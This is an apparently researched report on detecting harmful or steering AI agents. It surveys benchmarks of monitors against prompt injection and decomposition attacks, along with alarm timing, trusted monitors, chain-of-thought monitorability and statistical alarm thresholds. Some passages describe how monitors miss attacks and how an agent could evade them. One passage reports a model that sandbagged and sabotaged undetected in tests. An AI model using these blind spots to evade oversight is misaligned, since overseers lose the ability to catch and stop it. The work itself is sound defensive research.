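| What the reviewer reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: caught | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught |
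|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, judges the action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Whole history, judges the content | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole history, judges the action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Extracted quotations, judges the agent | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

Action and content reviewers perform about the same on decomposition attacks if they read the whole history. On injection attacks, the content reviewer performs close to chance. It gave 63% of the harmless runs the top score of 10, so any threshold low enough to flag a run has a false-positive rate of at least 63%.

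The reason is that every injection run, including the harmless ones, contains a planted instruction, so a reviewer that judges the content finds something malicious in both harmful and harmless runs. Nine other content reviewers, which read only the messages from users and tools, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59. When the researchers let one of them read the agent's messages too and asked it about the agent's latest action, its AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

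This is the clearest measurement of the problem with judging an agent by its inputs. The result depends partly on how the benchmark labels runs, because it counts a run as harmless if the agent ignores the planted instruction. An operator might reasonably want an alarm whenever such an instruction arrives, and many of the content reviewer's false positives would then count as correct alarms. But the benchmark's standard is the right one for catching an agent that steers toward unusual states.

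Guard models, which are classifiers trained to sort text into fixed categories of harm, had a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 on decomposition to 0.80 on injection, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own list made no difference on injection. Pramod and colleagues point out that no category covers an assistant acting on an instruction its user never gave. Presumably none covers steering toward a novel state either.

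The action reviewers' scores of 0.95 and 0.99 probably overstate how well they would do against a secretive agent. A Gemma 4 model wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and all of the tool results in the decomposition runs, and it wrote the injection runs as continuations of recorded runs. In every harmful injection run, the agent uses its first message after the planted instruction to name the target, such as the recipient of a payment, or to say that it is following the instruction. An agent with its own reasons for making the payment would not need to announce it so clearly.

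### The harm window

A reviewer that fires on the first message of every harmful run and one that fires after the damage can have the same AUC. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark three points in each harmful run. The evidence onset E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. The goal onset O is the first in which it commits to the final harmful goal, and O_exec is the first command at or after O, which carries out that goal. The harm window is the interval

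W = [E, O_exec]

and a reviewer gets credit for a run only if its first flag falls inside it.

In their example, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data over 72 messages, numbered from 0. At message 14, the agent drafts an email to trick employees into sending their passwords. At message 25, which is E, it commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the stolen data to the attacker, and at message 68 it issues the command. The window runs from 25 to 68, so a first flag at 14 is early and one at 71 is late.

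On injection attacks, the window is usually only two messages long, and the action reviewer with the whole history placed 95% of its first flags inside it. On decomposition attacks, the median window is ten messages, and reviewers that judge actions placed 33% to 50% of their first flags inside it. All these figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best threshold for each reviewer on the test data. The table shows the results on decomposition attacks when they set the threshold in advance on separate harmless runs. With those thresholds, the reviewers flagged 8% to 13% of the harmless test runs.

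| Reviewer (Gemma 4) | First flag in window | Too early | Too late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted quotations, judges the agent | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Latest message, judges the action | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole history, judges the action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Whole history, judges the content | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Unlike input detectors, which tend to fire too late, these reviewers tend to fire too early. Part of this problem comes from the scoring. The content reviewer often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it, so it received no credit. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17% to 41%.

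Many of the other early flags look useful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for somebody's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful but that the benchmark labeled too late, and one was a mistake. The benchmark doesn't count preparation as harm, but an operator who wants early warning would want an alarm at message 14.

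A flag inside the window can still come too late to prevent intermediate harm. In the example, a first flag at message 67 earns full credit, although the passwords were stolen long before. The window measures only whether the reviewer can stop the final goal, so an operator who cares about intermediate harm would need a separate window for each loss.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because Claude Opus 5 chose the evidence onsets and a model from another company picked exactly the same message in 27 of 40 runs. The model that wrote the decomposition runs was told the harmful goal, so it could have left clues for the reviewers. To check this, the researchers had it rewrite 50 runs without being told the goal, and the content reviewer did about equally well on them.

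### Agents that stop in time

The copies that end in a refusal are a harder test. Each is identical to a harmful run until the agent declines to continue. If it declines at E, it has done nothing harmful by the benchmark's definition. With most models, reviewers that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs, even though their thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs.

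Much of this is unavoidable, as it was for goal recognition when the routes to different goals shared a stretch. The same early alarms that seem useful on the harmful runs count as mistakes on the harmless copies.

With most models, the content reviewer also gave the refusal itself a high score, averaging 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, though a better prompt might fix this. The reviewer was scoring the tasks, and an agent that declines because a series of tasks looks like fraud has confirmed that they look like fraud. A reviewer that reads the maintenance agent's reasoning could make the same mistake. If the agent writes that wiping the live disk would free the most space but destroy the records, and then chooses a retired disk, a careless reviewer might flag it for mentioning the live disk.

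These flags may not be false positives, because the user did ask for something harmful, but they still take up the time of whoever reviews the alarms. A limit of 10% is also generous. Pramod and colleagues report that with a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of main reviewer and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma 4, because too many harmless runs received the top score.

### Trusted monitors

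A second copy of the agent would probably understand the agent's plans better than any other reviewer. But if training gave the agent an unwanted aim, the copy probably has it too and could rate a dangerous plan as harmless. An operator can instead use a trusted monitor, which is a reviewer that the operator believes does not share the aims it is looking for. Operators often choose a weaker model for this role because they assume it is less able to pursue and hide such an aim. But a weaker model may not understand what the agent is doing.

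The benchmark gives some idea of how much computing power a reviewer needs. Pramod and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 as the action reviewer. Each reviewer saw the whole history and could flag at most 10% of harmless runs. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Reviewer size | Decomposition: caught | Injection: caught | Injection: first flag in window |
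|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.9% | 46.3% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 72.9% | 58.5% |
| 9 | 92.6% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| 27 | 94.9% | 99.8% | 94.2% |

The smallest reviewer's performance drops relatively little on decomposition attacks, where the requests add up to something recognisably bad. It misses more than half of the injection attacks, where it has to notice that an ordinary-looking payment or email isn't part of the user's task. Spotting steering is probably more like spotting injection attacks.

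A model's size is only a rough guide to how well it monitors. Llama 3.1, an older model with 70 billion parameters, caught 79.3% of the injection attacks, fewer than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. What the monitor is asked to judge also matters. On injection, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.61 when it judged content, while the 2-billion-parameter version had an AUC of 0.81 when it judged actions. An operator with a weak trusted monitor should therefore improve the monitor's instructions before giving up on it.

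No reviewer in the benchmark had a motive to hide anything, so these results can't show how much an operator gains from a trustworthy one. The agents' actions were also simple enough for a mid-sized model to write, so the results can't show how well a small reviewer would handle more complex ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes an agent that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A small reviewer might read every command in such an attack without recognising what the commands do together.

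An operator can reduce the trade-off without eliminating it. It can use a strong untrusted reviewer alongside a weak trusted one and act on an alarm from either. The strong reviewer's alarms are worth investigating even if the absence of an alarm doesn't show that an action is safe, although adding a second reviewer also produces more false alarms. Pramod and colleagues cite evidence that combining different monitors helps more than combining the same number of copies of one. The operator can also make the agent's work easier to follow by requiring short steps and commands that name what they affect. For example, the firm could require the maintenance agent to name its disks.

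### Predicting an act that has not happened yet

Most of the harmful transcripts above contain a step that is harmful by itself. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) removes such steps. It consists of 1,000 paired trajectories in academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Each pair shares a task, but one version also has a hidden unethical objective. The benchmark cuts off the unethical version just before its first overtly unethical act, and the reviewer has to predict whether the run is heading for one.

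In one example, a university committee publishes its admissions criteria, adjusts the weights in its scoring scheme and discusses how well applicants fit particular professors. Each step is normal, but together they prepare the committee to secretly favour applicants with ties to certain staff. GPT-5-mini wrote the runs, and a language model then replaced phrases that gave the objective away, such as "frame as".

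The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of unethical runs flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the runs are unethical, so a reviewer that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The table gives the F1 for all the steps before the overt act and for only the first 40% of those steps. The second column is an average over the five domains.

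| Reviewer | F1, all steps before the act | F1, first 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.907 | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini (wrote the runs) | 0.852 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 0.796 | 0.27 |
| Classifier on Llama 3.3's internal states | 0.774 | 0.04 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.79 |
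| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning on | 0.588 | 0.18 |
| Best guard model | 0.261 | 0.15 |

A reviewer with an F1 below 0.667 isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The guard models score badly because they flag few of the unethical runs. An operator might still prefer them to a reviewer that flags every run, but they clearly don't provide early warning.

The second column matters more for lead time. In one eight-step run, the first overt act is step 7, so the first 40% of the earlier steps is about two steps. At that point, most reviewers flag hardly anything. This may be partly correct, because two steps toward an unethical goal can look exactly like two steps toward an ethical one. GPT-5-mini's score stays high, but it also wrote the runs. GPT-4o's score improves with a shorter prefix, which is hard to explain because the prefix contains less evidence. It would be unwise to treat that result as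 proof that early detection is possible until someone reproduces it.

### Misses, false alarms and the human score

In real use, far fewer than half of runs are unethical. *PreAct-Bench* recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in two collections of real chatbot conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave.

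At that rate, Gemma3-27B misses 13.9% of the unethical runs, but only 34.9% of its flags are correct. GPT-5.4 misses 30.8%, and all of its flags are correct. The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical runs and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the seven model versions in their main comparison qualifies. By F1 alone, Gemma3-27B looks slightly better than GPT-5.4, but most operators would probably find GPT-5.4 more useful. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the ethical runs in the test, but a true false-positive rate of one in a thousand could easily produce the same result, and would matter if steering is rarer than that.

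GPT-5.4 was the most advanced model the researchers could use under European data rules. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5.4's score is weak evidence of how well the best current reviewer would perform.

The human score of 0.907 should also be treated with some caution. It comes from a sample of 40 of the 200 entries in each domain, with at least two annotators for each run. The researchers removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, which raises the human average, but kept weak models in the table. Agreement between the remaining annotators was only moderate (Krippendorff's α averaged 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People can evidently do the task, but the filtering may explain part of the seven-point gap between them and Gemma3-27B.

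The runs are synthetic and only 5 to 10 steps long. A real agent may take hundreds of steps, most of them unrelated to its aim, and the benchmark can't show whether a reviewer would find the relevant ones. The benchmark's steps are also written descriptions of what somebody does rather than commands, which probably makes each step's purpose easier to see.

### Why reasoning made reviewers less suspicious

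Switching on reasoning lowered the average F1 of all four Qwen3 models in *PreAct-Bench*. The largest became a worse reviewer, as its miss rate rose from 26.8% to 52.3% with almost no change in precision (the share of its flags that were correct). The 8-billion-parameter model's miss rate also rose, from 31.8% to 44.5%, but its precision rose from 44.5% to 82.8%. Its threshold for flagging had mainly become higher, and F1 from a single yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish that from worse judgement.

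The researchers read some of the reasoning behind the misses and had GPT-5-mini sort the rest into categories. In the two most common categories, the model either trusted anything that resembled a formal procedure or assessed the steps separately without considering their combined effect. In one case, the model identified that a family's financial summaries would "reduce scrutiny" but interpreted this as privacy rather than secrecy. Few misses occurred because a model required proof before suspecting anything.

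When the models were asked how likely a run was to turn out badly, reasoning brought their estimates closer to human ones. So it seems best to ask a reviewer for a probability and let the operator set the threshold. The prompt should also ask what the steps would accomplish together.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it can give an earlier warning than goal recognition, which couldn't identify steering in the maintenance run before step 6. If the agent writes before step 2 that it plans to wipe the live disk, a reviewer could raise the alarm with a lead time of nine steps.

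*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls a chain of thought monitorable if a monitor can use it to determine whether the model is taking dangerous actions. This requires the incriminating reasoning to appear in readable form whenever a harmful action needs reasoning to succeed. Monitorability can fail because the model reasons illegibly or in a code, or doesn't write its reasoning down. The requirement doesn't cover actions simple enough to need no reasoning, which might include wiping the fullest disk.

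Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches the reasoning that produced the answer. A reviewer can catch an agent whose account is incomplete, as long as the account includes the incriminating part, but it can't treat a harmless account as evidence that the plan is harmless. A model might also write a safe plan and then do something harmful, which has to be tested separately.

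Reading a model's reasoning can reveal much more than reading its output alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that pass their input through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the models' actions, which were written answers to questions, did much worse than monitors that saw only their reasoning. In several examples, the final answer became shorter as the number of passes increased and no longer mentioned the hint that had influenced it, while the reasoning still did. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and do not take them as evidence of deliberate concealment. An agent that has to issue commands also leaves more evidence in its actions than these models left in their written answers.

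### When the reasoning becomes less informative

A reviewer that relies on an agent's stated reasoning can become less effective when the agent's developer releases a new model. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation reports a substantial decrease for most output lengths.

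*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI tested this in two ways. In one set of tests, the researchers did nothing to change what Astra revealed. In the other, they gave it an incentive to evade monitoring, and it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Monitoring could still miss a harmful action that takes only a single command.

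OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but if the system that raised the flags relied on the agent's reasoning, a model whose reasoning is less incriminating would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same. Comparing the models on independently confirmed harmful actions would avoid this problem.

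Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to read for reasons unrelated to any one model's aims. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' concern about Astra's reported use of a looped design. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

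According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal monitoring covers whole trajectories, including chains of thought, and alerts people who can stop the work. But OpenAI also says that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

An operator can test how much a reviewer depends on the agent's words by removing them. Pramod and colleagues did this with their content reviewer on 50 decomposition attacks. It caught 70% with the full text, 72% with the user's stated intent masked, and 84% with the agent's commentary masked as well. The threshold stayed the same throughout, so the rise may only mean that masked text looks suspicious. Still, the commands alone were evidently enough to catch most of these attacks, because sending stolen passwords looks suspicious even without commentary. The steps in *PreAct-Bench* are designed to look innocent,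 so a reviewer that couldn't see the agent's reasoning there would have much less evidence to use.

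## Setting the alarm, measuring how early it comes and responding to it

A monitor's score is of little use until an operator decides how high it must be to raise an alarm and how to respond when it does. Deliberate steering is probably rare, so both decisions are harder than the published error rates suggest.

### When steering is rare

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and each session has 200 actions. If the errors are independent, a harmless session has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, chance of raising no flag, so the monitor flags about 18% of harmless sessions. Suppose also that one session in 10,000 involves steering, and that the monitor catches 80% of those. In a million sessions, it then flags 80 of the 100 that involve steering and about 181,300 harmless ones, so about one flagged session in 2,270 involves steering.

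A monitor that caught all 100 would only improve this to about one in 1,810. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only 0.008% of harmless sessions, or about one wrong flag in 2.5 million actions. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, an operator would need to run the monitor on about 37,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

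In practice, false alarms cluster in a few sessions rather than occurring independently, because an odd but legitimate task tends to set off a monitor repeatedly. This somewhat reduces the number of harmless sessions flagged. If false alarms came in groups of ten, the monitor would flag only about 2% of harmless sessions, and one in 250 flagged sessions would be a true alarm.

To improve on this, the operator can have a second, more careful reviewer check every flagged session, or replace the 200 separate decisions with one score for the whole session. The table shows how each change would affect the example, using invented error rates.

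| Set-up | Harmless sessions flagged, per million | Steering sessions flagged, out of 100 | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any single action | 181,300 | 80 | 1 in 2,270 |
| Second reviewer confirms 90% of real flags and 1% of false ones | 1,813 | 72 | 1 in 26 |
| Second reviewer confirms 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones | 18,130 | 72 | 1 in 253 |
| One score per session, flagging 0.1% of harmless sessions and catching half of the steering | 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 21 |

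The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because the only harmless sessions the reviewer sees are those that one monitor has already flagged by mistake. The reviewer's error rate on ordinary sessions is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on these.

A session score does well even though it catches less steering, because it has one chance to raise a false alarm instead of 200. But a score computed at the end of the session comes too late to prevent anything. The operator needs a running score, with a threshold that limits false alarms over the whole session rather than at each step.

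### Measuring how early an alarm comes

Not all of an alarm's lead time is usable. In the maintenance example, an alarm with a lead time of two steps is useless because it comes after step 8. The operator should therefore measure lead time back from the last step at which stopping the agent would help. The operator should also convert steps into time, because an agent that issues a command every five seconds takes three steps in fifteen seconds, which is much less time than a person needs to read an alert.

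Average lead times leave out steering sessions in which the alarm never went off, and one very early alarm can offset several late ones. A more informative measure is the share of all steering sessions in which the alarm came early enough to act on.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to measure the timing of alarms, with 9,429 runs of coding agents averaging about 13 steps. The researchers collected 127 incident patterns from security databases, reports of AI failures and agents they had monitored at work. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write pairs of runs in which one agent does its task and the other goes "rogue" at a step fixed in advance, for example by copying out passwords, raising its own permissions or destroying data.

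Let r be the first rogue step and d the step at which a monitor first raises a flag. The main measure, the early intervention rate, is

EIR = (caught rogue runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3) / (all caught rogue runs)

The benchmark also reports the intervention gap (the average of d − r) and the share of the text from the rogue step onwards that the flag would have stopped. The monitor checks each action before it runs, so a flag at step r can still prevent that step.

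The early intervention rate covers only the rogue runs that a monitor catches. The last column below shows this rate multiplied by the share caught, which gives the proportion of all rogue runs that the monitor flags inside the window. The results come from 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, based on incident patterns not used to develop the monitors.

| Monitor | Rogue runs caught | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Rogue runs caught inside the window |
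|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Text patterns, then GPT-4.1-mini if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 0.93 | 86% |

A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 0.24, so the text patterns' 0.23 is no better than chance. Their first flag came five steps before the rogue step on average, because the patterns match code that also appears in ordinary work. The benchmark counts only the first flag in each run, so a monitor that flags a harmless line at step 2 and the real violation at step 8 gets no credit for the second flag. But the text patterns flagged 93 of the 108 rogue runs and 84 of the 108 clean ones, so their flags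 carried very little information under any scoring rule.

The three language models differ in their early intervention rates but catch almost the same share of rogue runs inside the window. o4-mini's rate of 0.97 looks best mainly because it raises no alarm on more of the runs it would have been late for or missed. It would suit an operator who needs to keep false alarms low, although its false-positive rate of 0.9% is based on one false alarm in 108 clean runs, and the true rate could easily be 5%.

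Felicia and colleagues also calculate what share of alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in their larger test set. The share is 60% for GPT-4.1-mini and 8.9% for the text patterns, so an alert from the patterns raises the probability that a run is rogue from 8.1% to 8.9%. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, about one in 590 GPT-4.1-mini alerts would be real.

The combined monitor classified 74.2% of steps using text patterns alone and sent the rest to GPT-4.1-mini. This reduced the cost from $0.30 to about $0.08 per thousand steps. But GPT-4.1-mini never checked the steps that the patterns had marked as clearly rogue or clearly harmless, so many of the mistakes made at that stage became final. A cheap first stage works better if it only selects steps for the second stage to review, and if it selects nearly all the rogue ones.

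These results depend heavily on the test set. On 1,278 other runs from the same benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini's false-positive rate was 36.4% instead of 5.6%, it caught 62% of rogue runs instead of 95%, and its early intervention rate was 0.59. The text patterns' false-positive rate fell from 77.8% to 18.6%. The researchers attribute this to the larger set using the same templates that the patterns were developed on, which they say made its clean runs artificially easy for the patterns and artificially hard for the language model. That explains the patterns' result better than the language model's. With the larger set's error rates, only about 13% of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be real at a base rate of 8.1%.

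The benchmark's labels also have weaknesses. The annotators were members of the research team. According to the main text, they reviewed every run, but according to the appendix, they reviewed only the disputed runs and a fifth of the others.

### Whether a flag before the first bad step counts

An alarm raised before an agent's first rogue step can improve a monitor's score in one evaluation and reduce it in another. StepShield counts it as a false alarm, much as Pramod and colleagues' harm window does. But predictive monitors are designed to raise such early alarms. DreamGuard's evaluation counts them as successes, and *PreAct-Bench* tests only for them.

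StepShield's rule suits its own data. The agents in it turn rogue abruptly, at a step that the prompt specified, and the researchers checked that the earlier steps contained no detectable violation, so a monitor has no evidence to use before then. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found the same lack of early evidence in attacks where poisoned tools slip encrypted fragments of a program into the results that agents read. Three detectors raised only 0.5%, 0.9% and 0% of their successful alarms before the first fragment appeared. The researchers remark that an earlier alarm would have been a guess. The agents in that study had no part in planning the attack, so nothing they did beforehand could have revealed it.

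An agent that steers deliberately has its aim before it does anything harmful, and it often has to prepare first. In the maintenance run, an annotator could reasonably choose step 8 as the first bad step because nobody can undo it. StepShield's window would then cover steps 8 to 11. Flags at steps 9 and 10 would count as early, even though the records could no longer be recovered by then. Flags at steps 6 and 7, when the agent queues the wipe and removes the write protection, would count as false alarms. The predictive definition is better for this case.

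However, a monitor that flags every session at step 1 would also score well on this measure. The operator can guard against this by comparing how often the monitor has flagged steering sessions and harmless ones by the same step. If it has flagged 60% of steering sessions and 2% of harmless sessions by step 6, a flag by then multiplies the odds of steering by 30. A flag from StepShield's text patterns, which flagged 86% of rogue runs and 78% of clean ones, multiplies the odds by 1.1.

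Benchmarks would also be more useful if they labelled the step in each run where evidence of the aim first appears and the last step at which stopping the agent would help. In the maintenance run these are steps 6 and 8, so a flag before step 6 is a guess and one after step 8 is too late.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Most of the thresholds in the studies described here come from trying out values on past data. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing one that comes with a promise about false alarms. The operator collects the scores of n harmless sessions and compares each new session with them:

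p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-positive rate the operator will accept. With 999 past sessions and an α of 1%, it raises an alarm when at most nine past sessions scored at least as high as the new one.

The promise holds because a harmless new session from the same source as the others is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This argument doesn't depend on how much steering the monitor catches, so it applies even to a useless score. The 1% is also an average over all harmless sessions, so debugging sessions could have a false-positive rate of 10% if the rate for other kinds is low enough. Since p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the rate of 0.008% in the earlier example would require at least 12,499 past sessions.

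To get a running alarm, the operator can turn these p-values into a series of bets. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with a stake of 1. In the simplest version, it multiplies the stake after each observation by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and may depend only on earlier observations. With ε at −1, the stake grows by up to half when p is near 0 and shrinks by up to half when p is near 1. On harmless data, every value of p is equally likely, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The stake therefore has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value, so an alarm at 1,000 would flag at most 0.1% of harmless sessions, however long they last.

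This guarantee makes the alarm slower. Because the stake can grow by no more than half at a time, it needs at least 18 observations to reach 1,000, so the alarm could not have fired in the ten-step maintenance run. Prinster and colleagues tested their method on three sets of tabular data with false alarms limited to 1%. On average, it needed 116 to 190 observations to detect a harmful change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks prediction errors directly. Betting more aggressively could make the method react faster to a single extreme score, but it would lose more on ordinary ones. The method seems better suited to detecting that an agent's behaviour has changed over many sessions than to stopping one session in time.

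### When the agent chooses its own inputs

All of these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the observations doesn't depend on their order. An agent can break this condition just by changing its behavior.

Suppose 5% of past sessions included disk changes, and the operator chose a threshold that flags 10% of harmless sessions with disk changes and 0.5% of those without, or about 1% overall. If the agent then starts making disk changes in half of its sessions, the false-positive rate rises to 5.25%, although neither kind of session has become more dangerous. An agent that instead moved its activity into sessions that tend to score low could pursue an aim there with less risk of an alarm.

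Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied this kind of feedback in protein design, where a model learns from measured proteins and then proposes new ones. The new proteins depend on the old data, so the two are not exchangeable. To correct for this, they weight each past observation by how likely it is under the new way of choosing, divided by how likely it was under the old one. In the disk example, each past session with disk changes gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The reweighted record has the same mixture as the new sessions, and a threshold based on it restores the 1% rate. The full method also accounts for how different past data would have changed the model's proposals.

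An agent chooses again after every observation, so its shifts accumulate. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that valid calibration is still possible in this and nearly any other case if the operator can calculate how probable each possible ordering of the observations was. That calculation is usually impractical. With 100 initial observations and ten further choices, the exact calculation for such an agent has more than 10²⁰ terms, while an approximation that considers only the last three choices has about 1.3 million.

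In protein-design tests with a neural network, approximations using the last three or four choices kept the predicted ranges correct at least as often as promised for all ten rounds. Ordinary calibration and the one-step method both fell short of the promised rate. But some of the approximations' ranges became infinitely wide, so they were correct but uninformative. Limiting how far the agent could shift its choices kept the ranges finite and still correct at the promised rate. Prinster and colleagues call this the control-consistency dilemma, because controlling something means changing it, while statistics requires consistency.

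These repairs work under conditions that a steering agent could easily violate. The relation between inputs and outcomes has to stay the same. This always holds for proteins, but an agent that learns to describe its plans more innocently changes the relation between what it does and the score it receives. The operator also has to know how likely the agent is to choose each action. This is easy when the operator wrote the selection rule, but for a language model it would mean calculating the probability of each command under many reordered histories.

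The most serious restriction here is that every new input must have been possible before. Fannjiang and colleagues make this a condition of their main theorem because calculating the weight would otherwise involve dividing by zero. Many novel states fail this condition, so the repair covers an agent that does familiar things in new proportions but not one that brings about something new.

*WATCH* instead estimates the weights from incoming data and raises an alarm when reweighting no longer makes the new data look like the old. This avoids needless alarms when, say, a hospital's patients become slightly younger. A second test, of the inputs alone, helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have moved too far. If only the main test does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. In a test with images, the method raised no alarm when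 60% of them were moderately distorted, but it did when 70% were severely distorted. An agent that changed its inputs gradually might benefit from the same tolerance.

The guarantee in *WATCH* also has a condition that the paper's first four versions left out. An observation may depend on which observations came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say the experiments are unaffected, because the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested. The condition can easily fail for an agent's individual actions. For example, whether an agent can wipe a disk depends on whether it last removed or restored the disk's write protection. The guarantee is more likely to hold if an operator applies the method to whole sessions that each start afresh.

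### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take an approach that doesn't require exchangeability. They consider a set of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. They use Bayes' rule to update each theory's probability as observations arrive, then look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They do this because averaging the theories' forecasts can greatly underestimate the risk if the true theory has a low probability.

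To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them by current probability and choose a number α between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to the α above.) A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The result is that, if α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

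true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set

at every step and for every action the agent considers. The agent may choose its actions in any way it likes, because the proof allows each observation to depend on everything before it.

Suppose there are three theories about the disk that the maintenance agent wants to wipe, and each had a probability of one third at the start. (The numbers are again invented.)

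| Theory | Probability now | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is retired | 90% | 1% |
| The disk is retired but holds some shared files | 8% | 20% |
| The disk is live | 2% | 95% |

The average probability of harm is 4.4%, so a monitor with a threshold of 10% would allow the wipe. For a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.0167. With an α of 0.015, all three theories stay in the set, the bound is 95%, and the monitor blocks the wipe. The bound is valid but very cautious. With a million equally likely theories at the start, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and almost any theory that predicted harm could block an action.

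A simpler version applies when the observations are independent and come from one fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm that this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent.

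Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps and learns which ones give the highest rewards, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the run. The monitor rejects any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and the run also ends if it rejects all ten. With a very small α, the monitor prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly everything, so the agent got little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, its results ranged from slightly worse to slightly better than those of simple averaging. The theory supports choosing a small α, but the simulation doesn't show that the resulting monitor would be practical.

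Even a monitor that used the true risks allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because risk accumulates over repeated actions, as false alarms do. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%. Keeping the total risk over 200 actions below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.005% per action.

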